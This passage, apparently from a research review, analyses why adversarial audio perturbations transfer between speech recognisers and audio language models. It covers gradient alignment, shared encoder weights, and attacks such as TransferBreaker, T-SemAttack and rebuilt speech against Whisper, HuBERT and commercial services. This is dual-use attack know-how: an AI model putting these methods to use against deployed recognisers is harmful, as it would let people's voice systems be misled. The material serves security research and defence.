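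**Stronger proxies.** Pretrained recognisers tend to be more accurate, and that alone may make them better proxies for creating attacks. The pretrained models that Olivier and colleagues fine-tuned on very little transcribed speech were vulnerable targets but poor proxies. Proxy quality may therefore explain why some attacks transfer better than others, including part of the weak transfer from the model without pretraining.

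Dropout and the other precautions in the search clearly raised the success rate. They can't explain why it differed so much between targets, because Olivier and colleagues tested every target with audio from the same kind of search.

A similarly careful search might also produce attacks that transfer between recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. Chen and colleagues make a related case, noting that image attacks transfer better when the search uses several models, random changes to the input, or momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They tried a momentum-based attack using a proxy model built with Kaldi, an older open-source toolkit. For two phrases, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", it produced audio that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services. Two phrases are few, but neither the proxy nor the method relied on self-supervised pretraining.

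Their experiments also suggest that the timing of the letters matters. In perturbed clips lasting one or two seconds, DeepSpeech spread the letters of "weather" over time much as it did for synthetic speech. In four-second clips, the timing was less similar. Two-second clips gave the best results overall, perhaps because recognisers agree more on sounds with the rhythm of real speech.

This may reconcile the two teams' results. The perturbations in Chen and colleagues' DeepSpeech tests were loud, so they may have contained robust features of the target phrase that any good recogniser has learned. Olivier and colleagues' much quieter perturbations had to rely more on delicate features, so it would matter more whether the models had learned the same ones. If so, running the careful search on two well-trained recognisers without self-supervised pretraining should produce loud attacks that transfer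 and quiet ones that do not. If the quiet ones also transferred, the search would explain more of the transfer than pretraining does.

### Measuring shared sensitivity

All these tests observe whether attacks succeed and infer the overlap from that. A more direct method compares gradients. The gradient of a model's loss with respect to the audio gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. If an attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the proxy's gradient, the loss of the target model $f_t$ changes by approximately

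$$L_t(x+\delta)-L_t(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_t(x)\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the same change harms both models most, and 0 when the proxy's best direction has no first-order effect on the target. For a targeted attack, the attacker steps the opposite way to lower the loss for the chosen sentence, and the same reasoning applies.

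*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested gradient alignment on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations made on them were. The alignment is also quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

However, the formula also includes the size of the target's gradient. Suppose one target has an alignment of 0.5 and a gradient of size 1, and another has an alignment of 0.2 and a gradient of size 5. The effects are $0.5\varepsilon$ and $1.0\varepsilon$, so the attack affects the less aligned model twice as much. *AS2T* reports that gradient sizes differ greatly between speaker-recognition models, and uses this to explain why attacks between two models may transfer well in one direction but badly in the other.

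Training can change how closely two models' attack gradients align, at least for images. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) compared ordinary networks with entangled ones, which are trained to mix the internal representations of different classes. In plots, the attack gradients of two ordinary networks formed common clusters. When one or both networks were entangled, the clusters lost their coherence and transferable perturbations became harder to find. This shows that a training objective can affect transfer, as the hypothesis about speech requires, although this objective made models less alike.

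*Hearing the Unspoken* found that its attack did more damage when transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT than in the other direction. The paper speculates that this is because of the models' training objectives. Choosing the right code among alternatives may give wav2vec 2.0 simply structured features, while predicting clusters may give HuBERT more idiosyncratic ones. The paper does not test this explanation.

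A simpler explanation for most of the difference is that the attack made on HuBERT was also weaker on HuBERT itself. In both directions, the average error rate on the other model was a little under half the rate on the model the attack was trained on. HuBERT-Large was also the best single proxy in the targeted attacks of Olivier and colleagues, though one would expect it to be a poor proxy if its features were especially idiosyncratic.

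Researchers could test the overlap hypothesis by calculating gradient alignment, using the loss for the attacker's sentence, for pairs of recognisers with and without self-supervised pretraining. Higher alignment in the pretrained pairs would support the hypothesis, especially if it predicted which attacks transfer. Since the formula describes only a small step, they would need to repeat the measurement during the search, which can take thousands of steps. A less direct method is to compare internal representations, as Raina and colleagues did when they compared the positions of tokens in different Whisper models to explain why their muting sounds did not transfer. *TransferBreaker* bases its defence on attack directions that two models share, but those models start from the same weights.

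### Do models rely on the same parts of a sound?

Kelly and Chockler (2026) studied the overlap between models without using adversarial perturbations. In *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, they asked which frequencies in a recording are sufficient for one model to classify it, and whether other models give the same classification from those frequencies alone.

Their software removes or alters frequencies and searches for a minimal set $S$ that still leads to the original class:

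$$f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(S)\big)=f(s)$$

Here $s$ is the recording and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the remaining frequencies back into sound. The model's confidence must also stay at or above half its original value. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the sets are approximately minimal. Kelly and Chockler then run other models trained for the same task on this reduced sound and count how often they output the same class.

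All 13 classifiers tested were fine-tuned from large audio models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. The table gives the range and average over all pairs of models, along with the rate for random guessing.

| Task | Range | Average | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | 15–47% | 26% | 10% |
| Emotion in speech | 2–79% | 18% | 14% |
| Fake speech, ASVspoof2019 | 19–88% | 55% | 50% |
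| Fake speech, In the Wild | 27–67% | 48% | 50% |

The music models evidently share some cues, but far from all. Kelly and Chockler point out that transfer was much higher for fake-speech detection, but that task has only two possible answers, and its averages are close to what guessing would give. Guessing is only a rough baseline, since a model may favour one class. All three fake-speech detectors, for instance, accept near silence as real.

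Sharing a pretrained model did not make transfer reliable. The three detectors were all fine-tuned from wav2vec 2.0 on the same data. Two were the same size, yet 88% of one model's reduced sounds worked on the other, and only 25% worked in the opposite direction. The third model relied on noticeably different frequencies. Kelly and Chockler removed the frequencies that were both sufficient and necessary for each model, then estimated how intelligible the remaining speech was. On a scale where 1 is best, it scored at most 0.07 for the first two models but as high as 0.63 for the third.

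This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which similar pretraining makes finished models depend on the same parts of the sound. It is weaker evidence against the version about speech recognition. Telling real speech from fake takes only one decision, so a fine-tuned model can rely on a few of the features it learned in pretraining, while transcribing a sentence probably takes many more. A recording can also contain several sets of cues that are each sufficient for the decision, and the software reports only one, so two models that can use the same cues might still yield different sets.

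A sufficient set also differs from a delicate feature, because it shows what a model can manage with, whereas an attack exploits whatever changes the model's output most easily. Kelly and Chockler note that their transfer rates are broadly similar to those of adversarial attacks and raise the possibility of a connection, but they did not attack the models. Repeating their test with recognisers, and running targeted attacks on the same pairs, would show whether attacks transfer between the models that accept each other's reduced sounds.

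## Attacks that carry over through shared weights and encoders

Two speech models can be alike in how they were trained or in the weights (the values that a network learns) they started from. HuBERT-Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large learned from unlabelled speech by similar methods, but each started from random weights, so their final weights differ. A version of Whisper fine-tuned on Polish, by contrast, starts from an exact copy of Whisper's weights. Olivier and colleagues attribute the transfer of targeted attacks to the training method. For attacks that only aim to cause errors, several experiments suggest that shared starting weights matter more. This would make attacks easier, because those weights often come from a model that anyone can download.

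### Attacking the part that nine systems share

An early experiment compared these two kinds of similarity directly. It used SUPERB, a benchmark in which researchers freeze a pretrained speech network and train a small model on top of it for each task, such as transcribing speech or identifying the speaker. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether someone could disrupt nine such tasks by attacking only the pretrained network, without knowing what the small models do.

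They averaged the outputs of all the network's layers into one representation $z$ and searched for the perturbation that moves it furthest from its normal value:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The formula contains no transcript, speaker or other label. Wu and colleagues made one set of perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and another on HuBERT, then tested each set on the systems built on either network. The table gives error rates for six of the tasks, averaged over three runs with 100 recordings each. The systems made no errors on the clean recordings.

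| Task | wav2vec 2.0, attacked with its own weights | wav2vec 2.0, attacked through HuBERT | HuBERT, attacked with its own weights | HuBERT, attacked through wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing words | 19.2% | 5.5% | 26.8% | 1.9% |
| Transcribing speech sounds | 28.3% | 5.1% | 18.7% | 2.2% |
| Spotting keywords | 34.3% | 9.0% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| Recognising what a command asks for | 44.3% | 11.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% |
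| Identifying the speaker | 18.7% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 6.3% |
| Recognising emotion | 20.7% | 12.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |

In transcription, perturbations made with the target model's own weights caused more errors than those made on the other model, with 3.5 times as many when the target was wav2vec 2.0 and 14 times as many when it was HuBERT. Loudness does not explain the gap on wav2vec 2.0, where the perturbations from HuBERT were slightly louder. Some of the effect still carried over between the networks, since random noise of about the same loudness caused word error rates of only 0.5% on wav2vec 2.0 and less than 0.1% on HuBERT.

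The gap was narrower for speakers and emotions, and on wav2vec 2.0 it was not much larger than the variation between runs. It is also unclear why anything transferred between the networks. Either their similar pretraining or their nearly identical architecture could explain it, and Wu and colleagues included no network without self-supervised pretraining.

Olivier and Raj's later attack on wav2vec 2.0 Base, described earlier, shows the same pattern. It harmed a model derived from Base far more than it harmed wav2vec 2.0 Large.

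### From a public model to private versions

SUPERB's frozen networks are an easy case because the attacker has the exact weights the target uses. Many organisations instead fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. The main experiment in *TransferBreaker* tests whether this protects them.

The team used four public recognisers. Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3-turbo learned from transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR, which covers 53 languages, and MMS-1B, which covers more than 1,000, were pretrained with self-supervision. The team fine-tuned each model on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, in four passes.

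For each test recording, they then searched for a perturbation that raised the public model's loss on the correct transcript. The search took 50 steps and did not use the fine-tuned model. The SNR was at least 27 dB, so the perturbation had at most about one five-hundredth of the speech's energy. The table gives the fine-tuned models' word error rates before and after the attack.

| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
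|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |

On average, the attack raised the word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. When the team mixed babble into the Polish recordings at 15 dB, with about 16 times the energy of the attack, the three models they tested had error rates between 13 and 23%, so sensitivity to noise alone does not explain the increase.

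The attack caused an average error rate of 88% on the Whisper models, almost as high as the 97% on the two models with self-supervised pretraining. Strong untargeted transfer therefore doesn't require self-supervised pretraining when the target is derived from the proxy.

However, the team didn't test the perturbations on unrelated models, so we don't know how much damage audio made on Whisper-medium would have done to, say, the fine-tuned MMS-1B. Wu and colleagues' results suggest much less damage, but they used a different attack and smaller changes to the transcripts.

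Word error rates near 100% also overstate the damage, since only about 48% of the characters were wrong on average. The two kinds of model also fail differently. Whisper's decoder can fall into a loop or write fluent text unrelated to the recording, which adds many inserted words to the error count. It turned one Portuguese sentence about a late train into a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. CTC models mostly replace words, lose them or break them into fragments, and their errors stay close to the damaged sound.

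### How much protection does fine-tuning give?

The paper describes the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a direct attack on the private model, but it reports no direct attack on the ordinary fine-tuned models for comparison. On the public models used to make the perturbations, the attack produced an average word error rate of 136% and an average character error rate of 75%. The character error rate of the fine-tuned models was about a third lower. Part of this reduction may be because the fine-tuned models transcribe the language better, since fine-tuning also lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 24.5% to 16.4%.

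Most of the protection from fine-tuning may come early. The team trained Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR on 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament and tested them along the way. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%, while accuracy on clean speech kept improving. The team also fine-tuned Whisper-medium on about 2.5 hours of Finnish, expanded fourfold with altered copies. Under attack, the public model had an error rate of 133%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned version.

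The team calls the weakness "fundamental" based on the 1,000-hour test. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models and one language, especially since training went through the recordings only once. The number of hours also doesn't measure how far the weights moved. Fine-tuning with larger updates, or replacing some layers, might reduce transfer more than adding recordings does.

The team also tested models it had trained to resist perturbations made on the public model. Those perturbations raised the trained models' word error rates only to between 22 and 33%. The team then simulated an attacker who knows about this defence and fine-tunes a copy of the public model in the same way. The table gives the range of error rates for Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR in Polish and Portuguese.

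| Model used to make the perturbation | Word error rate of the private model |
|---|---|
| Public model | 22–33% |
| Attacker's copy, fine-tuned on other recordings | 41–49% |
| Attacker's copy, fine-tuned on the same recordings with another random seed | 45–53% |
| The private model itself | 55–61% |

Training on the same recordings gave the attacker only about four percentage points more than training on different ones. The shared starting point and procedure seem to have mattered more than the data.

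In the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, no targeted attack transferred between copies of DeepSpeech, which did not start from a shared trained model. The models in the *TransferBreaker* test did, and the random seed affected only their fine-tuning, after nearly all of their learning was done. Attacks transferred better between these models, but the attack's goal also differed from the survey's, so the shared starting point can't account for all of the improvement.

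### Why a descendant inherits the weakness

The team explains the transfer with the gradient argument introduced in the previous section. The attacker can change each audio sample by up to $\varepsilon$. If $g_b$ is the public model's gradient, the best small step moves each sample in the direction of its sign. The loss of the target model, whose gradient is $g_t$, then changes by about

$$L_t(x+\delta)-L_t(x)\approx\varepsilon\sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{b,i})$$

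Suppose a recording has three samples, the public model's gradient is $(3,-1,2)$, and the target's is $(2,1,1)$. The attacker raises the first and third samples by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, which adds $2\varepsilon-\varepsilon+\varepsilon=2\varepsilon$ to the target's loss. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would raise all three samples and add $4\varepsilon$. The transferred step moves the second sample in the wrong direction but still adds half as much loss.

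Before fine-tuning, the two models' gradients are identical, so the transferred step is as strong as possible. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the original loss rewards only accuracy on natural recordings, so it does not specifically favor reversing the model's sensitivities. Two networks that start from different random weights do not begin with matching gradients.

This is plausible but untested for these models, because the team didn't measure the angle between the gradients. The formula also covers only one small step, while the attack takes 50. The team defends the approximation by citing earlier research in which first-order effects explained much of neural networks' vulnerability. Measuring the gradients at each checkpoint of the 1,000-hour test would show whether they stay as closely aligned as the attack results suggest.

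In principle, the argument applies to anything that aligns the models' gradients, including similar training and the overlapping features that Olivier and colleagues propose. Common ancestry is only a more direct reason to expect that alignment.

*TransferBreaker* includes no targeted attacks, so the best evidence on them is still Olivier and Raj's experiments with single proxies, which gave mixed results. Attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 Base worked far better on another Base model with the same pretrained weights than on Large. But attacks made on Large worked on Base almost as well as attacks made on another Base model.

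### Attacking several encoders at once

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces T-SemAttack, which targets systems when the attacker doesn't know exactly which model they were built from. Many of these systems combine a language model with a speech tokenizer, which turns sound into vectors or into codes from a fixed list. T-SemAttack tries to disrupt the tokenizers in many systems by attacking four proxies together: S3Tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and plain MFCC features.

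For each recording, the search makes the representation of the altered speech as unlike that of the original as it can, in all four proxies. In essence, it minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the representation that proxy $k$ computes. A second term penalises any part of the perturbation that the speech is too weak to mask, so the perturbation tends to hide under the loudest speech. The search runs for 500 steps and takes about 22 seconds for each second of audio.

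The table gives word error rates after the attack. Clean error rates were below 7% in every case. The first English collection has one speaker, and the second has many.

| Recogniser | English, one speaker | English, many speakers | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Large (proxy) | 157% | 189% | – |
| Whisper-Large (proxy) | 111% | 126% | 109% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 27% | 37% | 19% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 64% | 104% | 145% |
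| FireRedASR | 34% | 65% | 19% |
| Fun-ASR | 44% | 64% | 29% |
| iFlytek | 50% | 72% | 19% |
| Doubao | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 46% | 49% | 60% |

Zhang and colleagues report averages of 61%, 82% and 51% for the three collections, but these include the recognisers whose encoders served as proxies. Without them, the averages fall to 41%, 60% and 42%. Random noise of similar loudness gave these seven recognisers average error rates of only 4 to 5%, so the optimised pattern does transfer.

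Leaving out the proxies also narrows T-SemAttack's lead over AudioShield, the universal attack by Jin and colleagues. On the English recordings with many speakers, the paper's averages are 82% for T-SemAttack and 53% for AudioShield. On the seven other recognisers, they are 60% and 53%, and AudioShield was about twice as effective against Doubao. However, listeners found speech altered by T-SemAttack much easier to understand.

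The perturbation was clearly audible. Its SNR was 16 to 18 dB, so relative to the speech it had roughly ten times the energy of the perturbations in *TransferBreaker*. Twenty volunteers rated four altered utterances on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.0 for sound quality, 4.3 for how well the words matched the original, and 3.9 for how much the voice sounded like the same speaker. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or a street and say they aim for usable audio, not an imperceptible change. By that standard the attack mostly succeeds, although four utterances are a small sample.

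The attack also affected audio language models, whose word error rate averaged 58% across 11 combinations of model and speech collection. Qwen2-Audio's error rate rose from 3% to 97% on the English recordings with one speaker.

### What the shared direction shows

To explain the transfer, Zhang and colleagues looked for a change in the audio that disturbs all the proxies. They scaled the proxies' gradients to the same length and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best represents them all. They then used only this direction to attack HuBERT on 30 recordings.

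| Attack on HuBERT | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 192% |
| Shared direction only | 155% |
| What remains without the shared direction | 26% |

Nearly all of the damage therefore came from one direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a key reason for the transfer may be that several encoders are sensitive to the same directions.

The difficulty is that HuBERT's own gradient helped to define the direction. Suppose there are $K$ gradients, each with length 1, and every pair has the same small positive cosine $c$. The leading direction is then their average, and its cosine with each gradient is

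$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

With four gradients and $c=0.01$, this cosine is 0.51. The "shared" direction would partly align with each proxy's gradient even though the gradients had almost nothing in common. A perturbation in that direction could easily fool HuBERT, because part of it is an attack on HuBERT. If the gradients agreed substantially, with $c=0.5$, the cosine would be 0.79.

HuBERT could have a high error rate in either case, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues report that the proxies' gradients align but do not give their cosine similarity. A better test would compute the direction without HuBERT and then try it on HuBERT.

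Another experiment shows that loud or oddly shaped noise is not enough to confuse the model. Shifting the same perturbation in time, so that it no longer lined up with the speech, cut HuBERT's error rate from 193% to 14%. Random noise with the same energy produced an error rate of 10%. The perturbation works only on the recording it was made for, unlike the universal perturbations described earlier.

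Part of the effect may come from how recognisers compute features. In S3Tokenizer, the perturbation changed the waveform by 15% of its size, the mel spectrogram by 77%, and the encoder's output by 152%. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of this growth happened in the spectrogram, which a fixed formula computes before any learned layer. Two recognisers that use this formula could share some sensitivity without sharing weights or a training method. But Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for random noise, which also changes the quiet parts of a spectrogram. The formula also cannot explain the effect on HuBERT, which takes the raw waveform.

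### How independent are the targets?

A successful attack on a system outside the list of proxies shows transfer to an unrelated model only if the system shares no encoder with the proxies. Often it does share one. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that audio language models typically use Whisper's encoder. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba built Qwen2-Audio's encoder from the weights of Whisper-large-v3, and *ChildVox* (2026) gives the same origin for the encoder of Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 were two of the four audio language models that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

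Zhang and colleagues call their proxy "Whisper-Large" without giving a version, but they use large-v3 elsewhere in the paper. If the proxy was also large-v3, these two targets derive directly from it, and the attack on them resembles the one in *TransferBreaker* more than it resembles an attack on unknown systems.

Qwen3-Omni is a useful comparison because its encoder shares no weights with Whisper but resembles it in other ways. Alibaba trained the encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). *Whisper-AuT* describes the encoder's design as similar to Whisper's, and Alibaba trained it mostly on speech recognition.

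Common ancestry does not appear to decide how much harm T-SemAttack does to a model. If it did, the attack should have harmed Qwen3-Omni least, but it did not in a question-answering test with 100 audio samples and answers scored by a language model.

| Model | Origin of the encoder | Clean score | Score after attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 | 6.63 | 4.58 | 31% |
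| Audio Flamingo 3 | Whisper-large-v3 | 8.14 | 6.20 | 24% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Trained from scratch | 7.73 | 5.23 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not public | 7.81 | 5.89 | 25% |

This is weak evidence against the importance of ancestry. A model can often answer a question without recognizing every word, there is no comparison with random noise, and S3Tokenizer or HuBERT may have contributed to the effect on Qwen3-Omni.

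The transcription results are mixed. On the English recordings with one speaker, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 97%, close to Whisper's 111% and well above the 20 to 64% of the seven recognisers not used as proxies. This is what one would expect of a model descended from Whisper. On Chinese, however, its error rate was 79%, slightly lower than Gemini 3 Flash's 81% and far lower than VibeVoice's 145%.

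Zhang and colleagues don't say how the seven recognisers' encoders relate to the proxies, but some connections are possible. OpenAI developed both Whisper and GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, and S3Tokenizer comes from the speech synthesiser CosyVoice, whose lead author also worked on Fun-ASR. Neither fact shows that the systems share weights, but they might share training data.

In another test in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained the same small language model to understand spoken commands through each of several tokenizers, using only clean speech. The table gives the model's scores, where higher is better.

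| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| SNAC | 28.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| X-Codec 2 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The attack did far more harm than noise to StableToken and XY-Tokenizer, the two tokenizers that represented the commands best. It did little or no more harm than noise to the other four, and less than noise to two of them, SNAC and DAC, which were designed to compress and reproduce sound. T-SemAttack therefore seems to need a network that represents the content of speech somewhat as the proxies do. This favours similar training as an explanation, unless StableToken and XY-Tokenizer also inherited weights from Whisper or HuBERT, which the paper does not discuss. The other four also scored low on clean audio, which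 left less room for the attack to do more damage than noise.

In these experiments, untargeted attacks transferred most reliably between models with a common ancestor, but a common ancestor wasn't necessary. Wu and colleagues found much stronger effects with shared weights, and *TransferBreaker* found strong transfer to descendants of Whisper without any self-supervised pretraining. However, Qwen3-Omni's performance also dropped, although it doesn't share Whisper's weights, and the targeted attacks of Olivier and colleagues worked on models that had been trained separately.

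Adversarial audio that works on a commercial service is a security problem whatever the cause, but its success is weak evidence about another unknown service unless researchers know what the two have in common. Researchers could separate the causes by leaving out one proxy encoder at a time. If T-SemAttack without Whisper lost much of its effect on Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 but little on Qwen3-Omni, inherited weights would explain most of the success on the first two. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without its representation loss and without its limits on loudness, but not without individual encoders.

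## Whether transfer crosses between model families

T-SemAttack used HuBERT and Whisper's encoder as proxies at the same time, so it can't show whether audio made on one kind of recogniser also misleads the other. A sceptic could still argue that every exception described so far holds only within a family of similar models. The targeted attacks of Olivier and colleagues fit this view, since they worked well only on models with pretraining much like the proxies'.

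The sceptic's best evidence is in *Hearing the Unspoken*, which tested the same attack on a close relative of the proxy and on Whisper.

### Where the attack stopped

The small generator network plays a three-second perturbation over live speech at an SNR of 20 dB. The team tested 12 combinations of initial listening time (one to four seconds) and delay before playback (up to one second).

Perturbations from a generator trained against wav2vec 2.0 Large raised HuBERT-Large's word error rate from about 2% to between 5 and 19%. In the most successful setting, the median error rate within the three perturbed seconds was 56%. White noise of the same loudness changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so loudness alone doesn't explain the errors.

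The same perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small. To check whether the attack was the problem, the team changed it in three ways. They gave the generator the words the speaker was about to say instead of a language model's guess, used a single universal perturbation, and developed the attack on HuBERT instead of wav2vec 2.0. Whisper-small's error rate on clean speech was 3.9 to 4.2%.

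| Attack | Average error rate on Whisper-small | Highest in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| With the speaker's actual words | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Universal perturbation | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Made on HuBERT | 4.4% | 5.2% |

In each of the 48 tests, the median error rate within the perturbed three seconds was 0%, and fewer than 9% of the recordings lost 10 or more percentage points of accuracy.

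The universal perturbation gives the strongest reason to doubt that transfer crosses between model families. It raised HuBERT's average error rate to 8.5%, but Whisper-small seems not to have whatever weakness HuBERT shares with wav2vec 2.0.

However, all three changes kept the same basic attack, which added faint noise to three seconds of speech and used one proxy, always a self-supervised CTC model. The tests rule out the language model's guesses, the generator and the choice between two similar proxies as the reason for the failure. They don't show that every attack would fail on Whisper, and the team leaves open whether also training the generator on an encoder-decoder model would make the attack work.

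The team also didn't attack Whisper directly under the same restrictions. If a generator trained on Whisper-small itself could raise the error rate only to 6%, the failure would show that three seconds of faint noise can't do much to Whisper, whatever the proxy. *TransferBreaker* badly disrupted fine-tuned Whisper models with still quieter perturbations, so Whisper isn't hard to disturb in general. But those perturbations covered the whole recording, which the attacker knew in advance.

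### Why Whisper might resist

*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes the result to Whisper's architecture and training, and offers several possible reasons without testing them separately.

The decoder is the most plausible explanation. If noise ruins the last word of "she poured the tea into a cup", a decoder that has learned which words follow one another can often guess it. This works best when most of the sentence is intact, as in this example. When a perturbation covers the whole recording, the decoder has less context to guess from.

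Training on a large amount of transcribed audio may also have made Whisper robust to brief distortions. Comparing it with a similar model trained on much less speech would test this.

Whisper's log-mel input leaves out phase. The learned filters of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may respond to phase, so an attack made on those models could rely on changes that are missing from Whisper's input.

The remaining suggestion is that Whisper's encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at once, so it can use the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation. This doesn't explain much, because the Transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT can also use the whole recording.

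### Which model is the better proxy?

*Hearing the Unspoken* found wav2vec 2.0 to be a better proxy than HuBERT, but Olivier and colleagues got their highest single-proxy rates with HuBERT-Large. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies used HuBERT-Large and the 2026 test compared it with wav2vec 2.0 Large, which is about as big.

The goals and methods differ much more. The 2022 attack fitted a perturbation to a known recording to produce a chosen transcript, while the 2026 generator had to disrupt the transcription of new recordings, and any error counted as a success. The best model for steering a transcript towards a chosen sentence may not be the best one for training a generator to cause errors.

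The 2026 comparison also involves only two models. If attacks from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT do more damage than attacks in the other direction, either wav2vec 2.0 is a better proxy or HuBERT makes mistakes more easily. Only tests with more models could separate these explanations.

The difference is also less consistent than the overall averages of 11.3% and 8.4% suggest. The table splits them by delay.

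| Settings | wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT | HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (4 settings) | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| Delay of 0.5 or 1 second (8 settings) | 9.6% | 8.8% |

With a delay, each model was the better proxy in four of the eight settings. Without a delay, about half of the gap comes from one setting, where the generator listened for two seconds and the error rates were 19.0% and 3.9%.

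The two findings are therefore compatible. HuBERT-Large may well be the best single proxy for targeted attacks on a range of models. The 2026 results give little reason to prefer wav2vec 2.0 in general, and they can be explained without the team's proposal that HuBERT's training gives it more idiosyncratic features.

### Speech rebuilt from altered features

The most direct reply to the sceptic comes from the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which adds no noise to the recording. It turns the speech into features, changes those, and builds new speech from the result. The encoder $E$ is WavLM-Large, and the vocoder $V$ is a network that turns its features back into sound:

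$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\le 0.1$$

The change $\delta$ can be at most a tenth the size of the features. The attacker searches over 50 steps for the $\delta$ that makes the correct transcript least likely on Whisper-small, the only recogniser used in the search. Two penalties discourage sudden jumps between frames and extra energy at high frequencies, both of which would make the speech sound unnatural.

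Rebuilding the speech gives the attacker far more freedom than a limit on added noise allows. Delaying a pure tone by a quarter of a cycle leaves it sounding the same, but subtracting the original from the delayed tone gives a signal with twice the tone's energy, an SNR of −3 dB. A 20 dB limit would forbid this change. A vocoder doesn't have to reproduce the original waveform sample by sample, so it can make many such changes, along with others that recognisers do pick up.

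For comparison, the team ran five existing attacks on Whisper-small. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds noise by repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, and MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are variants meant to transfer better. The other two were the muting sound of Raina and colleagues and SlothSpeech, which is designed to overload a recogniser. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks for Whisper-small and for four versions trained to resist perturbations. The last column is a software estimate of sound quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

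| Attack | Whisper-small | Versions trained to resist | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 3.7 |
| PGD | 61% | 8–10% | 3.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 78% | 16–17% | 2.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 79% | 30–39% | 2.5 |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6% | 3.6 |
| SlothSpeech | 40% | 9% | 3.2 |
| Rebuilt speech | 75% | 67–71% | 3.5 |

Three of the older attacks did more damage to the model they were made on than rebuilt speech did. But only rebuilt speech kept nearly all of its effect on the versions trained to resist attacks, probably because that training had prepared them for added noise.

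The same rebuilt audio gave word error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. It therefore transferred between model families where the attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* had failed to, though in the opposite direction. Across all targets, including defended ones, its error rates averaged 26.6 percentage points higher than those of the strongest older attack.

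Most of the older attacks transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, where error rates often stayed close to those on clean speech. This partly supports the doubt that attacks transfer between model families. Noise made on a CTC model failed on Whisper, and noise made on Whisper mostly failed on CTC models.

Ten volunteers transcribed the rebuilt speech with a word error rate of 5.47% and heard no significant distortion in 92% of the clips. The group is small, and the paper gives no error rate for the same people on clean speech, but they clearly transcribed the rebuilt speech much more accurately than the recognisers did.

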